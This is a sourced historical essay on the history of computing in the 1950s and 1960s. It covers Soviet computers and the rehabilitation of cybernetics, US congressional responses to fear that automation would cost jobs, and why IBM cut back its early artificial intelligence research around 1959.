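| M-1 | Isaak Bruk's laboratory in Moscow | Early 1952 | Institute of Atomic Energy |
| Strela | Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction | 1953 | Nuclear weapons and missile designers |
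| BESM | Academy of Sciences, under Lebedev | Installed at the Academy's computing center in 1955 | Mostly military researchers |

The two small machines began with little support. Lebedev had 12 designers and 15 technicians, and the president of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences, a biologist, did little to help the project because he didn't see much use for computers. Bruk's nine people built the M-1 "semi-legally", as one of them remembered, almost as their chief's hobby.

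The government gave the large machines very high priority. In January 1950, the same month as Time's cover, it issued a secret decree for two competing projects, which became the BESM and the Strela. Stalin asked that the decree name the people personally responsible for each. The Academy's computing institute had 60 employees when it opened in 1948. By April 1952, two years into the press campaign, Lebedev's laboratory alone had almost 150, and the institute had moved into a large new building. The Ministry won the competition in 1954 and built seven Strelas, which went into military service.

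The weapons programs were the reason for this generosity. Mikhail Lavrentyev, an expert on explosions who became the institute's director in 1950, reportedly wrote to Stalin about the value of computers for defense. Lebedev told officials that a fast enough machine could correct a missile's course in flight. Every large Soviet computer of the period was used mainly for military work, although Agapov had mocked the Americans for putting their computer in uniform.

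### How cybernetics became respectable

The people who rescued cybernetics came from the same military projects. According to Cosmonaut's *Soviet Cybernetics* (2022), the army had sent Anatoly Kitov, a young officer, to the design bureau that was building the Strela. In 1952 he found a copy of Wiener's book in the bureau's secret library and decided cybernetics was a serious science. He wrote an article defending it with his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov. They later added a third author, Sergei Sobolev, the chief mathematician of the nuclear weapons program, whose reputation would be difficult to attack.

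The editors of Problems of Philosophy agreed to publish the article if the Party approved. Peters suggests that they may have expected a refusal and wanted someone else to take the blame. Officials in the Party's science department accepted that the attitude to cybernetics had to change, but said "an instantaneous split is not possible" and asked for public lectures first. Lyapunov and Kitov spent 1953 and 1954 giving them, and Materialist's article and the dictionary entry both appeared during that time.

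The first public sign of a change came from Warsaw, where six "Dialogues on Cybernetics" appeared in 1954. Peters notes that they treated the subject as worth serious discussion. In August 1955, Problems of Philosophy published "The Main Features of Cybernetics," which its three authors made as technical as they could. The paper described Wiener as a sharp critic of capitalism who feared that robots would replace ordinary workers. Four years earlier, Iaroshevskii had used a very similar warning as proof that Wiener hated humanity. In the same issue of Problems of Philosophy, the philosopher Ernest Kolman, who had long denounced mathematicians for ideological errors, gave cybernetics a respectable line of Russian and Soviet ancestors.

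After that, official acceptance came quickly. A Russian translation of *Cybernetics* came out in 1958, ten years after the original. In April 1959 the Academy of Sciences created a Council on Cybernetics under Aksel Berg, an admiral and radar specialist, with Lyapunov as his deputy. Wiener lectured to an overflowing hall in Moscow in 1960. In 1961 the Party's new program listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism, and newspapers began to call computers "machines of communism".

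American officials now became alarmed. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an adviser to President Kennedy, warned in a memo that the Soviet Union's commitment to cybernetics would give it "a tremendous advantage", and the administration set up a panel of experts to investigate. Schlesinger's fear of what a rival might do with computers was a reason to study them more.

### Whether the campaign held Soviet computing back

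Armer reported that Soviet writers blamed the earlier revulsion against cybernetics for their country's lag in computing. Berg had made the same complaint in secret reports in the mid-1950s. Berg and these writers knew the field well, but they also wanted money, institutes and status for cybernetics. After Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956, it was safe to blame a campaign from Stalin's time.

The dates count against blaming the campaign for the Soviet lag in computing. Lavrentyev told the Academy in October 1947 that the country risked falling behind in "machine mathematics", a year before Wiener published *Cybernetics*. In September 1950 he told his staff that they were 10 to 15 years behind the Americans. He must have been exaggerating, because the US Army had shown ENIAC to the public less than five years before. But Agapov's article had appeared only four months earlier and can't have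 caused a gap that already looked so wide.

Lack of money is no better an explanation. Armer also reported that Lev Gutenmacher, another Soviet computer designer, said money was easy to get. Gutenmacher may have meant only the good years after 1955, but the hiring at Lavrentyev's institute shows that funds were available during the campaign too. American computer literature also kept arriving. Technical books usually appeared in Russian within two years, once an editor had added a preface condemning the author's ideology.

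Gerovitch's archival research points to more practical obstacles. Vacuum tubes were so scarce that Bruk's group could get them for the M-1 only through Sobolev, who could requisition almost anything for the bomb program. Secrecy also kept knowledge from people who could have used it. In 1949 Fedor Maiorov submitted the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers, based entirely on published sources. The censors blocked it for two years, and the Party then allowed it to be published only as a classified book.

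The Academy and the Ministry also hid technical details from each other, because the winner of their competition would get to manufacture its machine. In 1955 an engineer at the Academy's institute complained that his colleagues knew more about foreign research than about the Ministry's. Lavrentyev, for the Academy, and the minister both protested about the same newspaper article in 1951, Lavrentyev because he thought it made Soviet computing look ten years out of date and the minister because he thought it gave away state secrets. The government did not announce that it had high-speed digital computers until October 1955, at a conference in West Germany.

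The campaign is more likely to have done harm outside the weapons laboratories than inside them. Gerovitch thinks that specialists severely limited the computer's use in biology, economics and the study of society by presenting it as a giant calculator. Such harm is hard to document, because a biologist who thought it wiser in 1952 not to ask for a computer would have left no record of the decision.

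But the military would probably have left him very little computer time anyway. When the Academy opened a nominally civilian computing center in 1955, a commission recommended reserving at least 20 percent of its time for unclassified science, but the center's users mostly ignored the advice. In December, Keldysh complained that 140 hours for the month, about 32 hours a week, were "clearly insufficient" for his weapons mathematicians, and asked for at least 50 a week. The cosmonaut Georgii Grechko, who worked on the BESM in the mid-1950s, remembered that nuclear researchers used it by day and rocket designers by night. Other fields got little time, perhaps five minutes for astronomers and half an hour for the chemical industry.

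While the campaign was still going on, two engineers in Bruk's laboratory, which had a copy of Wiener's book, argued for using computers beyond the military. At a discussion of cybernetics in 1954, Mikhail Kartsev said openly that he was less interested in military uses of computers than in wider ones. Nikolai Matiukhin proposed using them for economic planning and cited American businesses as an example. Neither man seems to have suffered for it. In 1957 Matiukhin joined a project to build a computer network for air defense, and Kartsev took charge of a computer for military radar. Both spent the rest of their careers on defense work.

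## Fear for jobs and the response of the US Congress, 1949–1966

Soviet writers accused American capitalists of wanting to replace workers with robots. Norbert Wiener had already raised a milder version of that worry with the head of the American auto workers' union. Congress took it up six years after Wiener did, and spent far more time on fear for jobs than on fear of thinking machines, probably because the workers at risk had unions and votes.

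### Wiener's letter to Walter Reuther

In 1949 a leading industrial corporation asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic controls. He turned the company down and wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers. *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949) describes the machine he would have recommended, a small, cheap, fast computer connected to a factory. Photoelectric cells and thermometers would send it readings as numbers, and its output would turn shafts that moved the machinery. Sensors would send the shafts' positions back to the computer. If an oven was 20 degrees too cool, for example, the computer might open a gas valve slightly, check the valve and the temperature, and adjust again.

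Manufacturers could mass-produce a single computer design because users could program it for each process. Wiener thought the computer would lead to "the factory without employees", and gave the automobile assembly line as an example. He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, but thought there might be large-scale unemployment within two years if a war forced employers to replace workers who joined the armed forces.

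Norbert Wiener suggested that the union could help produce the machines and keep the profits for labor, or try to suppress the ideas completely. He promised to support either policy without payment, but warned Walter Reuther that Wiener's silence would not stop other people from developing the ideas, because they were "very much in the air".

Reuther replied with interest, but the union did neither. According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, the experience frustrated Wiener and left him suspecting that labor leaders had a limited view of what was coming. The Korean War, which began ten months after the letter, partly tested his two-year forecast. By 1953 American unemployment was below 3 percent, but the war was smaller than the one Wiener had in mind, and manufacturers did not yet have computers that could run a factory.

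Time's *Come the Revolution* describes a dinner in Manhattan where Wiener repeated his warning to the Society for the Advancement of Management. Another speaker, Luther Gulick of the Institute of Public Administration, estimated that the new machines could replace 78.4 percent of the men in factories with more than 100 employees and 16.5 percent of white-collar staff, though nobody could have known these figures so precisely. He expected the machines to replace about 7.5 million workers within ten years.

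A vice president of Remington Rand, which had bought Eckert and Mauchly's company, told the same audience that its UNIVAC computer could calculate the payroll for 10,000 employees in 40 minutes. He didn't say how many clerks that would replace. He was confident that his company had not created a "Frankenstein" that would wreck society, because people had always accepted new tools gradually.

### UNIVAC on election night

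Millions of Americans heard about UNIVAC on November 4, 1952, when CBS used it to forecast the presidential election. NBC had a smaller "electronic brain" called Monrobot. ABC had no computer. According to a Time report quoted in Infostory's *First Computer-Based Predictions of Presidential Elections* (2013), ABC's news director, John Madigan, promised results from several famous commentators and "about 20 other human brains".

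The race between Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson had looked close. With just over 3 million votes counted, UNIVAC's forecast gave Eisenhower 438 electoral votes to Stevenson's 93, and odds of 100 to 1 in his favor. CBS did not broadcast this forecast. According to Eyes of Generation's *Election Night*, the mathematician running the forecast, Max Woodbury, added new data, and at 9 p.m. the correspondent Charles Collingwood announced odds of only 8 to 7. Eisenhower won by 442 to 89, so the first forecast was off by four electoral votes. Late that night Collingwood admitted that CBS had withheld it.

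Accounts differ about who held back the forecast. Eyes of a Generation blames the head of CBS News, who scoffed at it, while WRVO (2012) says the programmers probably withheld it because the result looked ridiculous. The time of the forecast, usually given as 8:30, is also uncertain, according to IEEE-USA InSight. Remington Rand had good reason to repeat the story of a machine that was right when people doubted it. Computer History Museum's *Election Night 1952* (2024), drawing on research by the journalist Ira Chinoy, credits the company's publicity campaign with spreading the story. The console that viewers saw beside Collingwood was a mock-up, according to Computer History Museum's *Have you got a prediction for us, UNIVAC?*

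The broadcast is better evidence of awe and rivalry than of fear. The political commentators whose work UNIVAC was imitating mostly teased it. Chinoy found footage in which Eric Sevareid of CBS sounds rather gleeful when the computer seems to be in trouble. Time's *Counting the Votes* reports that UNIVAC forecast Democratic majorities of 64 in the House and 23 in the Senate for the next congressional elections, then "completely reversed its field" two hours later.

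### How automation reached Congress

Early in 1955 Reuther, who by then also led the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation of unions, testified before Congress's Joint Committee on the Economic Report. According to Time's *The Full Measure*, he described an automatic engine-block line on which 41 workers did what had once taken 117. He predicted that electronic controls would eventually run entire plants and offices, and demanded that the government start planning for automation now to prevent mass unemployment.

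Benjamin Fairless, chairman of U.S. Steel, replied the next day that automation had become "a kind of modern bogeyman". He pointed out that the number of telephone operators had risen by 79 percent between 1940 and 1950 despite dial telephones, and the number of accountants by 71 percent despite electronic business machines. He said that over 15 years the population had grown by 22 percent and jobs by 35 percent. Time also printed his estimate that a 1955 car made with the tools of 1908 would cost more than $65,000.

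Fairless was right that machines had not stopped employment from growing. But starting his comparison in 1940 made the growth look more impressive, because the United States was still recovering from the Depression and millions of people were out of work. Growth in national employment would also have been little comfort to the 76 workers who were no longer needed on that engine line.

Reuther did not want to stop automation. At a CIO conference that April, speakers discussed a guaranteed wage that would support workers while they retrained and found other jobs. An article in the Marxists Internet Archive called Reuther's position utopian because he assumed that capitalism could solve the problem. In June the auto workers persuaded Ford to supplement laid-off workers' unemployment benefits, which was less than the guaranteed annual wage the union had wanted.

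The joint committee had meanwhile told its Subcommittee on Economic Stabilization, under Representative Wright Patman of Texas, to study automation. According to the opening statement at the October hearings, in the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), the committee first became interested because rising productivity mattered to the economy. Its interest then grew "by the week and month" as newspapers and magazines ran stories that asked whether automation was a blessing or a curse. The statement calls these articles a striking sign of public concern. Public worry was thus one documented reason for the congressional study, though not the only one.

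### What the subcommittee found

The subcommittee heard 27 witnesses over nine days. The largest group was industrial executives, including the heads of General Electric and Studebaker-Packard. Six witnesses were union officials. Others included Vannevar Bush, the Secretary of Labor, the director of the Census Bureau and John Diebold, a consultant who had helped popularize the word "automation".

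No one from IBM or Remington Rand was on the witness list. The historian Charles Yood, whose research in IBM's archives is the subject of Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, says the business-machine industry had to run a full-scale publicity campaign, including testimony to Congress, to counter the idea that electronic brains destroy jobs. If he means testimony at these hearings, the manufacturers must have submitted it in writing.

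In Time's 1955 article *The Brain Builders*, Thomas Watson Sr. of IBM compared automation to wind, steam and electric power, none of which had made human labor less valuable. Time added that the number of American office workers had risen from 5.1 million to 8.1 million in ten years, even though offices had automated more than any other workplace.

The Joint Committee on the Economic Report printed the subcommittee's report in November. A witness had defined automation as "the automatic handling of parts between progressive production processes", which fit a car factory and did not require a computer. The subcommittee instead used the word for almost any new technology, including computers, transistors and better weather forecasts, so readers can learn little about computers in particular from its findings.

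No witness before the subcommittee had opposed automation. The subcommittee expected new industries and repair work to replace many of the lost jobs, but warned against assuming they would replace all of them. It was most concerned about middle-aged workers whose skills might suddenly become obsolete, and about towns that depended on one employer. Members had heard that automation in Detroit meant unemployment in South Bend, Indiana, and that diesel locomotives were partly to blame for persistent unemployment in Altoona, Pennsylvania, where railroad shops were important employers.

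The hearings had begun with a worry about a surplus of workers, but the report's strongest warning was about a shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled workers, which the members found "most disturbing". Witnesses told them that the Soviet Union was graduating engineers nearly twice as fast as the United States and technicians 30 or 40 times as fast.

The subcommittee made eleven recommendations, beginning with a prosperous economy in which people who lost their jobs could easily find others. It saw no need for broad economic legislation, because the Employment Act of 1946 already committed the government to promoting employment. It also asked for more education, a better public employment service, help for depressed areas, better statistics and further study. It wanted employers to treat retraining as part of the cost of new machines, and unions to avoid "a blind defense of the status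 quo".

In the report's only reference to thinking machines, the members complained that the industries that "create and boast of 'thinking machines'" should not shift the resulting problems onto government and labor. They proposed no tax, license or other limit to enforce this.

### Nine layoffs and 700 missing jobs

The best evidence on what computers did to office jobs came from the Labor Department's Bureau of Labor Statistics. *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg, 1960) covered 20 private offices that had installed large computers between 1954 and 1956. These machines cost over $1 million to buy or $25,000 a month to rent. In 18 of the offices, researchers traced everyone in the units whose work moved to the computer, from six months before its installation until a year after.

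| What happened to the employees | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in the same position | 1,498 | 53.3% |
| Moved to another position in the same unit | 552 | 19.7% |
| Transferred to another unit | 279 | 9.9% |
| Transferred to the computer unit | 52 | 1.9% |
| Quit | 328 | 11.7% |
| Retired, died or took leave | 77 | 2.7% |
| Discharged | 13 | 0.5% |
| Laid off | 9 | 0.3% |

Only nine of the 2,808 people were laid off, but about 700 jobs disappeared, so the layoff figure does not fully answer Reuther. Yood calls it "a bit misleading" because companies moved people to other departments and relied on women leaving when they married or became pregnant. Weinberg's own numbers support Yood. In total, 427 people left the companies and another 331 left their units for other work, together 27 percent of the original staff. Employment in the units fell by about 25 percent, so managers had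 replaced very few of them.

The study did not include the people most likely to lose from the switch to computers, the clerks whom the companies would otherwise have hired. Total employment at 17 of the offices grew by 7 percent in four years, while clerical employment in the whole country grew by 15 percent. Only 52 of the 915 people in computer jobs came from the units whose work the machines had taken over. A typical programmer was a man aged 25 to 34 with some college education.

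Some companies planned for turnover. During the changeover to computers, one hired married women temporarily to fill vacancies, so that permanent employees could take the jobs later. An insurance company moved women, and men likely to be drafted, into units it expected to computerize next.

The study also covered a prosperous period. Weinberg cautioned that he didn't know whether enough people would have quit during a recession to make layoffs unnecessary. At one company where business had shrunk, workers lost their jobs at the end of 1958, after the study period.

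The study does document that fear affected employers. According to Weinberg, managers made special efforts to calm employees because people expected computers to save so much labor. Most of the offices promised that nobody would lose a job or take a pay cut because of the computer. At one company, some departments accepted transferred workers they didn't particularly need because the president had announced there would be no layoffs. Many of these companies already had a policy of keeping permanent employees, so fear may have made them announce the policy more than it made them adopt it.

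The "giant brain" image probably deterred few business customers, although Yood suggests that it was perhaps the biggest reason computers were slow to reach their potential in business. Manufacturers were making so few computers that the companies in Weinberg's study waited an average of 15 months for delivery, and one waited two and a half years. No union in the study opposed the machines, but the image did make employees suspicious when efficiency experts came to study their work.

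### Recession and the 1962 Act

Congress kept returning to automation as unemployment rose. The annual rate was 4.4 percent in 1955, 6.8 percent in 1958 and 6.7 percent in 1961, after recessions that began in 1957 and 1960. In 1960 the joint committee collected follow-up papers in *New Views on Automation*. In its March 1960 hearings, *Office automation and employee job security* (1960), the House Subcommittee on Census and Government Statistics also considered clerks whose offices were adopting computers. The House Education and Labor Committee's hearings on the causes of unemployment, *Impact of automation on employment* (1961), fill 793 pages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Selected Annotated Bibliography* (1962) lists more than 500 works on automation and related changes, nearly all published since 1956.

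At a press conference in February 1962, President Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the 1960s was to maintain full employment while automation was replacing men. He said the country would need 25,000 new jobs a week for ten years, both for people displaced by machines and for newcomers to the labor force. That comes to 13 million jobs, but Weinberg reported that the labor force was expected to grow by 13.5 million during the decade. Kennedy's figure therefore reflected labor force growth much more than the effect of machines, and would not have covered even the newcomers.

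A month later Kennedy signed the Manpower Development and Training Act, under which the government paid for unemployed people to learn new skills and gave many of them an allowance while they trained. Fear of automation was a documented reason for the law. The Act had the Secretary of Labor study the effects of automation, and its House sponsor, Elmer Holland, had chaired the 1961 hearings.

It is hard to say whether Congress would have passed a similar training law without the fear of automation. Unemployment was high, and a year earlier Congress had passed the Area Redevelopment Act, which offered loans and training to places that had lost mines, mills and other industries. As the economy recovered and experienced workers found jobs again, officials soon gave more of the new law's training places to young people and adults with little schooling.

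Computers can account for very little of the unemployment that worried Kennedy. Weinberg estimated that Americans were using about 2,000 computers of all sizes early in 1959. If each had eliminated as many jobs as the large machines in his study, about 39, the total would have been 78,000, equal to roughly 2 percent of the 3.7 million people out of work that year. This rough figure may be too high, because most computers were smaller than those in the study and many did scientific work, or too low, because companies kept finding new uses for them after the first year.

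Clerical workers were more exposed to computers than almost anyone, but in 1959 their unemployment rate was 3.7 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for the whole labor force. Factory machinery, diesel locomotives and weak demand for goods probably did more harm to employment than computers did.

One railroad in Weinberg's study had agreed to pay benefits for up to five years to clerks who lost their jobs to a computer, but not to those who lost them because business was slow. The two causes were hard to separate, and management and the union needed considerable negotiation to decide which clerks qualified.

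### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 a group of writers, economists and activists told President Johnson that retraining and similar measures would fail. According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science publisher Gerard Piel and the economist Robert Theobald prepared their statement. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and Michael Harrington, author of a famous book on American poverty.

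The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) named three revolutions, in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", by which it meant the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. It focused mostly on cybernation, arguing that most people could buy goods only because they had jobs. If machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labor, many people would have no wages to buy them with, and poverty would persist amid abundance.

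The committee therefore wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income "as a matter of right". It also proposed public works, housing, mass transit and the training of another 100,000 teachers a year.

As evidence, the committee cited output per hour of work, which had risen by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963. It also thought more than 8 million people wanted jobs and had none, twice the official count, which left out people who had given up looking. That criticism of the official count was fair, but the productivity figures were weaker evidence, because output per hour usually rises quickly when an economy recovers from a recession and factories use their idle capacity again.

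The ninth item in the committee's program was to use the government's licensing power "to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation". The committee probably meant this to reduce hardship, since it rejected calls to slow technology down and wanted planners to encourage cybernation. But officials could also have used the power to delay a company's computer. The committee did not say who would need a license or on what grounds an official could refuse one.

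Two weeks later, an assistant counsel replied politely for the White House, pointing to Johnson's war on poverty and his request for a commission on technological change. Life's *Own the Machine* (1964) called the signers "far-out thinkers". Congress enacted neither the guaranteed income nor the licenses.

### The commission of 1964–1966

Kennedy had proposed a commission on automation in July 1963, during a dispute over whether railroads still needed firemen on diesel locomotives. At a hearing in July 1964, Senator Joseph Clark called the Secretaries of Labor and Commerce to testify on bills to create one (Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower, *Nation's Manpower Revolution*, 1964). Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that August. Its 14 members included Reuther, Thomas Watson Jr., who now ran IBM, the economist Robert Solow,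 and the sociologist Daniel Bell. Howard Bowen, a university president and economist, chaired it.

In its February 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and that the main cause of persistent unemployment since the 1950s had been slow growth in demand. Slow growth in demand can cause unemployment even without a sudden leap in technology. Suppose 100 workers each produce 100 units a year, or 10,000 in all. The next year there are 101 workers, and slightly better machines let each produce 103 units. With these machines, everyone has a job if customers buy 10,403 units, but if they buy only 10,200, employers need about 99 workers and two people are unemployed.

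Judging by output per hour, productivity was improving steadily but not dramatically. In the private economy, it had risen by about 2 percent a year in the decades before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2 percent a year since 1947. Without agriculture, the postwar figure was about 2.5 percent. Much of the acceleration had therefore come from farms, where computers had little effect compared with tractors and fertilizer.

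Economic conditions also weakened the case for alarm. Johnson signed a large tax cut in February 1964, and spending on the Vietnam War rose in the following years. Unemployment averaged 3.8 percent in 1966, although companies had been buying computers faster than ever. The economy could therefore provide work for most people while computers spread, though computers may still have displaced some workers. The encyclopedia article *The Triple Revolution* quotes Bell's later statement that the cybernetic revolution "quickly proved to be illusory". Bell had signed the commission's report, so he was partly defending his own conclusion.

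The commission nevertheless proposed that the government create about 500,000 public service jobs for people who could not find other work, provide two years of free education after high school, and consider a minimum income for every family. Reuther and two other union leaders signed the report but complained that it lacked urgency.

The federal government did little with the commission's main proposals. Unemployment was low, so few politicians saw an emergency, and the war was taking up money and attention. In 1969 President Nixon proposed a minimum income for families with children, mainly as a welfare reform, but the Senate blocked it. The commission had recommended no limits on computers and wanted the government to use them to match unemployed people with vacancies across the country. In 1968 the public employment service opened its first computerized job bank, in Baltimore.

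## Why IBM gave up artificial intelligence research, 1952–1962

In the late 1950s IBM had one of the world's strongest artificial intelligence groups, but a few years later it had dropped most of the group's projects. The usual explanation is that IBM's salesmen thought intelligent machines would frighten customers. If that is why the work ended, fear harmed research more at IBM than it had at Harvard, Manchester or Moscow.

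John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, coined the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for a summer workshop he was planning on machines that could learn and solve problems. Nathaniel Rochester, the chief designer of IBM's 701 computer, was one of three people who signed the proposal with him. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy recalled that they met because IBM was giving MIT a newer computer, the 704, to share with other New England colleges. He represented Dartmouth, and Rochester came to visit.

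### What IBM's researchers built

Rochester ran a research department at IBM. According to *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from the Taiwanese university NCCU, he also managed the company's game-playing projects. In 1956 he and three colleagues used an IBM 704 computer to simulate a network of nerve cells and test a theory of how the brain works.

The best-known project was Samuel's checkers program. Burck reported that a game of checkers involves about 10<sup>40</sup> possible choices, so the program looked only a limited number of moves ahead. It adjusted the weights in its scoring and stored positions it had encountered, with their outcomes, so that it could look them up later.

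McCarthy said the program also used some form of a shortcut now called alpha-beta. Suppose the program has found that move A guarantees it a score of at least 5. If the first reply it examines to move B would limit its score to 2, it can reject B without examining the other replies, because they can't make B better. If each move allows eight replies, the program examines 9 positions instead of 16. McCarthy, who proposed the same shortcut for chess, explained that a player who sees that a move will lose the queen doesn't normally look for other problems with it.

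Alex Bernstein and three colleagues presented a chess program for the 704 at a computer conference in 1958, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The program chose seven plausible moves in each position and looked four moves ahead, counting both players' turns. That came to 2,800 positions and took about eight minutes. It played a complete game, but not well. Samuel said in 1964 that no chess program yet played much better than an "advanced novice".

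The geometry project began at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, where Marvin Minsky suggested that a program could use a diagram to prove theorems. Rochester liked the idea and gave the job to Herbert Gelernter, who had just finished a Ph.D. in physics. Gelernter's program worked backward from the theorem. To prove that two line segments were equal, for example, it might look for two triangles that contained them and try to prove the triangles congruent. Most such intermediate statements could not be proved, so the program checked each one against the diagram and dropped any that were false there.

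The diagram saved a great deal of work, though it could not prove anything. If a program can try ten ideas at each of three steps, there are 1,000 possible routes to a proof. If the diagram eliminates eight of the ten ideas at each step, only eight routes remain. Gelernter's machine could prove theorems at about the level of high-school geometry.

### What the witnesses remembered

The best-known account of what happened next is in Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979). In a passage that NCCU quotes, she says IBM's official reason for letting Bernstein play chess on the first 704 was that a successful program would show business people that computers could solve problems as hard as their own. But at a company meeting, stockholders challenged the president, T. J. Watson, to explain why IBM was wasting money on games.

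McCorduck writes that sales executives worried instead that customers would find the machines too "psychologically threatening" to buy. They therefore began a hard-sell campaign to present the computer as nothing more than "a quick moron", and the argument that machines only do what they are told became a kind of slogan.

McCarthy had consulted for IBM and spent two summers there. When Nils Nilsson suggested in a 2007 interview that IBM had lost interest in artificial intelligence, McCarthy replied that the company had developed "actual hostility" to it. He said IBM had stopped using the word "computer" and begun saying "data processing machines" because the new name would frighten its customers less. Then in 1959, he said, the company "somehow" decided that artificial intelligence was a bad idea and discontinued it.

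Both witnesses connect fear with what IBM told its customers, but neither clearly says that IBM ended the research because of fear. In McCorduck's passage, the executives respond to the fear with a sales campaign, while the president has to answer a complaint about money. McCarthy describes the change of name and the end of the research as two aspects of the same hostility, but his "somehow" suggests that he didn't know why IBM ended the research. NCCU goes further than either, concluding that Watson had had enough and that IBM therefore suspended its projects.

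Forty years after *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck's *This Could Be Important* (2019) gave a simpler version, which she called "the usual story" and said she had first heard from Samuel. In this version, the elder Thomas Watson worried that loose talk about intelligent computers would scare customers away. But Watson had handed the company over to his son in May 1956 and died the next month, so he can't have ended the research in 1959. He could have influenced the names IBM gave its machines earlier in the decade.

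The elder Watson doesn't seem to have been afraid of the checkers program. According to a story told after Samuel's death, Watson predicted that its first demonstration would raise IBM's stock price by 15 points, and it did. If the story is true, the head of the company saw the program as good publicity. A few years later, some stockholders thought the chess program was a waste of their money.

McCorduck had good sources. SNAC, a guide to archives, lists Rochester, Samuel and Gelernter among the people whose interviews are in her collection from 1972 to 1979. But they were recalling events from more than a decade before, and as researchers they would have known what managers told them, but not necessarily what the managers had discussed among themselves. Someone whose project has lost its support may also prefer to think that it was too impressive for the customers than that it wasn't worth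 the money. Historians have since used McCorduck's interviews to tell the field's early history in other ways.

McCarthy admitted that he had forgotten when IBM changed its vocabulary and guessed that it might have been as early as 1955. He was at MIT by 1959, so what he knew about that year's decision probably came from friends still at IBM.

A document from the time would be better evidence than these memories, and one may have existed. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, mentions an internal IBM report of about 1960 that opposed broad support for artificial intelligence. It cites no source for the report and does not name the report's author or describe the reasoning. The chapter that mentions the report relies mostly on published accounts and interviews, so its description may be secondhand.

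The mention is still useful because it places IBM's turn against the field within a year or so of McCarthy's date. Opposing *broad* support is also milder than hostility, because the company could still pay for a few selected projects. But the report can show that fear was the reason only if its author discussed customers. If the author wrote about cost or poor results instead, the usual story would be mostly wrong.

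### What IBM called its machines

The evidence that fear affected IBM's language is stronger, though McCarthy's account of the word "computer" needs some correction. IBM had not been calling its large machines computers in the first place. It named the one it installed in Manhattan in 1948 the Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator, and by 1953 it was selling the 701 as one of its "Electronic Data Processing Machines". Gelernter and Bernstein finished their programs several years later, so that name can't have been a response to artificial intelligence research at IBM.

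IBM also had a reason to prefer the new name that had nothing to do with fear. For decades it had sold punched-card machines to companies that needed to sort records, send bills and calculate payrolls. "Data processing" described that work, while "computer" suggested mathematics. McCarthy may still be right that the new name also seemed less frightening, especially to managers whose clerks were already worried about "giant brains".

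IBM knew about the popular image. Penn State reports that in the summer of 2000 Yood found boxes of newspaper cartoons, magazine articles and press releases about it in the company's archives. In one cartoon from the 1950s, a boss shouts at an employee that the company doesn't pay him to think because it has an electronic brain for that. The joke must have had extra meaning at IBM, whose motto was "THINK". The boxes support Yood's view that the industry's publicity campaign responded to public anxiety, and McCorduck's account of the sales executives is consistent with that view.

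IBM allowed its researchers to publish on artificial intelligence. In October 1958 the company's own research journal published Gelernter and Rochester's article "Intelligent Behavior in Problem-Solving Machines". The next year it published Samuel's checkers paper, which had "machine learning" in its title. Any effort by the sales department to hide the idea that machines could learn did not keep it out of the journal.

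Time's *Encounters with the Archgenius* notes that Gelernter declined to say "whether our machine is indeed behaving intelligently". He may have been following company policy, but a scientist could easily have made the same choice without pressure. Anyone could check the program's proofs, but calling it intelligent would have started an argument about what the word meant.

IBM kept using this sales message after the first generation of AI programs. McCorduck remembered full-page IBM advertisements from about 1981, in news magazines and The New York Times, assuring readers that computers were only big dumb machines that could never think. In 1983 a legislative assistant in Washington told her that IBM had agreed to support large government spending on a new generation of computers, provided nobody called them AI machines. The second account is hearsay, but if accurate, it suggests that IBM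 objected more to the name "AI" than to the research.

The leaders of the teams that later built IBM's backgammon program and its chess computer Deep Blue also insisted that these did not "think" in the human sense, according to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*. By then IBM was advertising its success at games, so the denial doesn't show that the company was trying to hide anything.

### What stopped and what continued

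IBM continued some of its artificial intelligence work after 1959. The National Research Council's history says that research on checkers and chess went on after the company's interest cooled. That history, NCCU's article and Stanford University's obituary, *Professor Arthur Samuel*, together give a rough idea of what happened to each project.

| Project | What happened after about 1959 |
|---|---|
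| Checkers | Samuel continued the work at IBM and took it to Stanford when he retired in 1966 |
| Chess | Bernstein eventually became a psychiatrist, but IBM did some further work on computer chess |
| Geometry | Gelernter published the programming language he had developed for it in 1960, then returned to physics |
| Brain simulation | Rochester stayed at IBM and worked on hardware |

The Stanford obituary reports that Samuel went to Europe for IBM, where he helped set up its laboratories, especially the one in Zurich. NCCU claims that he went there to join IBM's competitors, who were interested in his checkers project, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Samuel also became editor of IBM's research journal, and in 1964 Burck described him as a consultant to the company's director of research. Managers hostile to machine learning would have been unlikely to give its leading practitioner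 these jobs.

IBM's publicity in 1962 is even harder to reconcile with the usual story. That year Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM's press materials described as a Connecticut champion and a master player. *Arthur Lee Samuel*, a biographical page on a personal website, says that IBM's marketing staff heavily promoted the win, although Nealey didn't become state champion until 1966. A photograph in a book published in 1962 shows Samuel watching another game. Its caption, which the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints, says that the computer is about to win and type "Sorry, you lose".

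If IBM's sales executives had decided by 1959 that game-playing programs were too frightening for customers, they had changed their minds or lost the argument by 1962. They may have thought checkers too harmless to alarm anyone, or one office at IBM may have advertised clever machines while another promised that computers were morons. In any of these cases, fear did not lead to a general ban on the subject.

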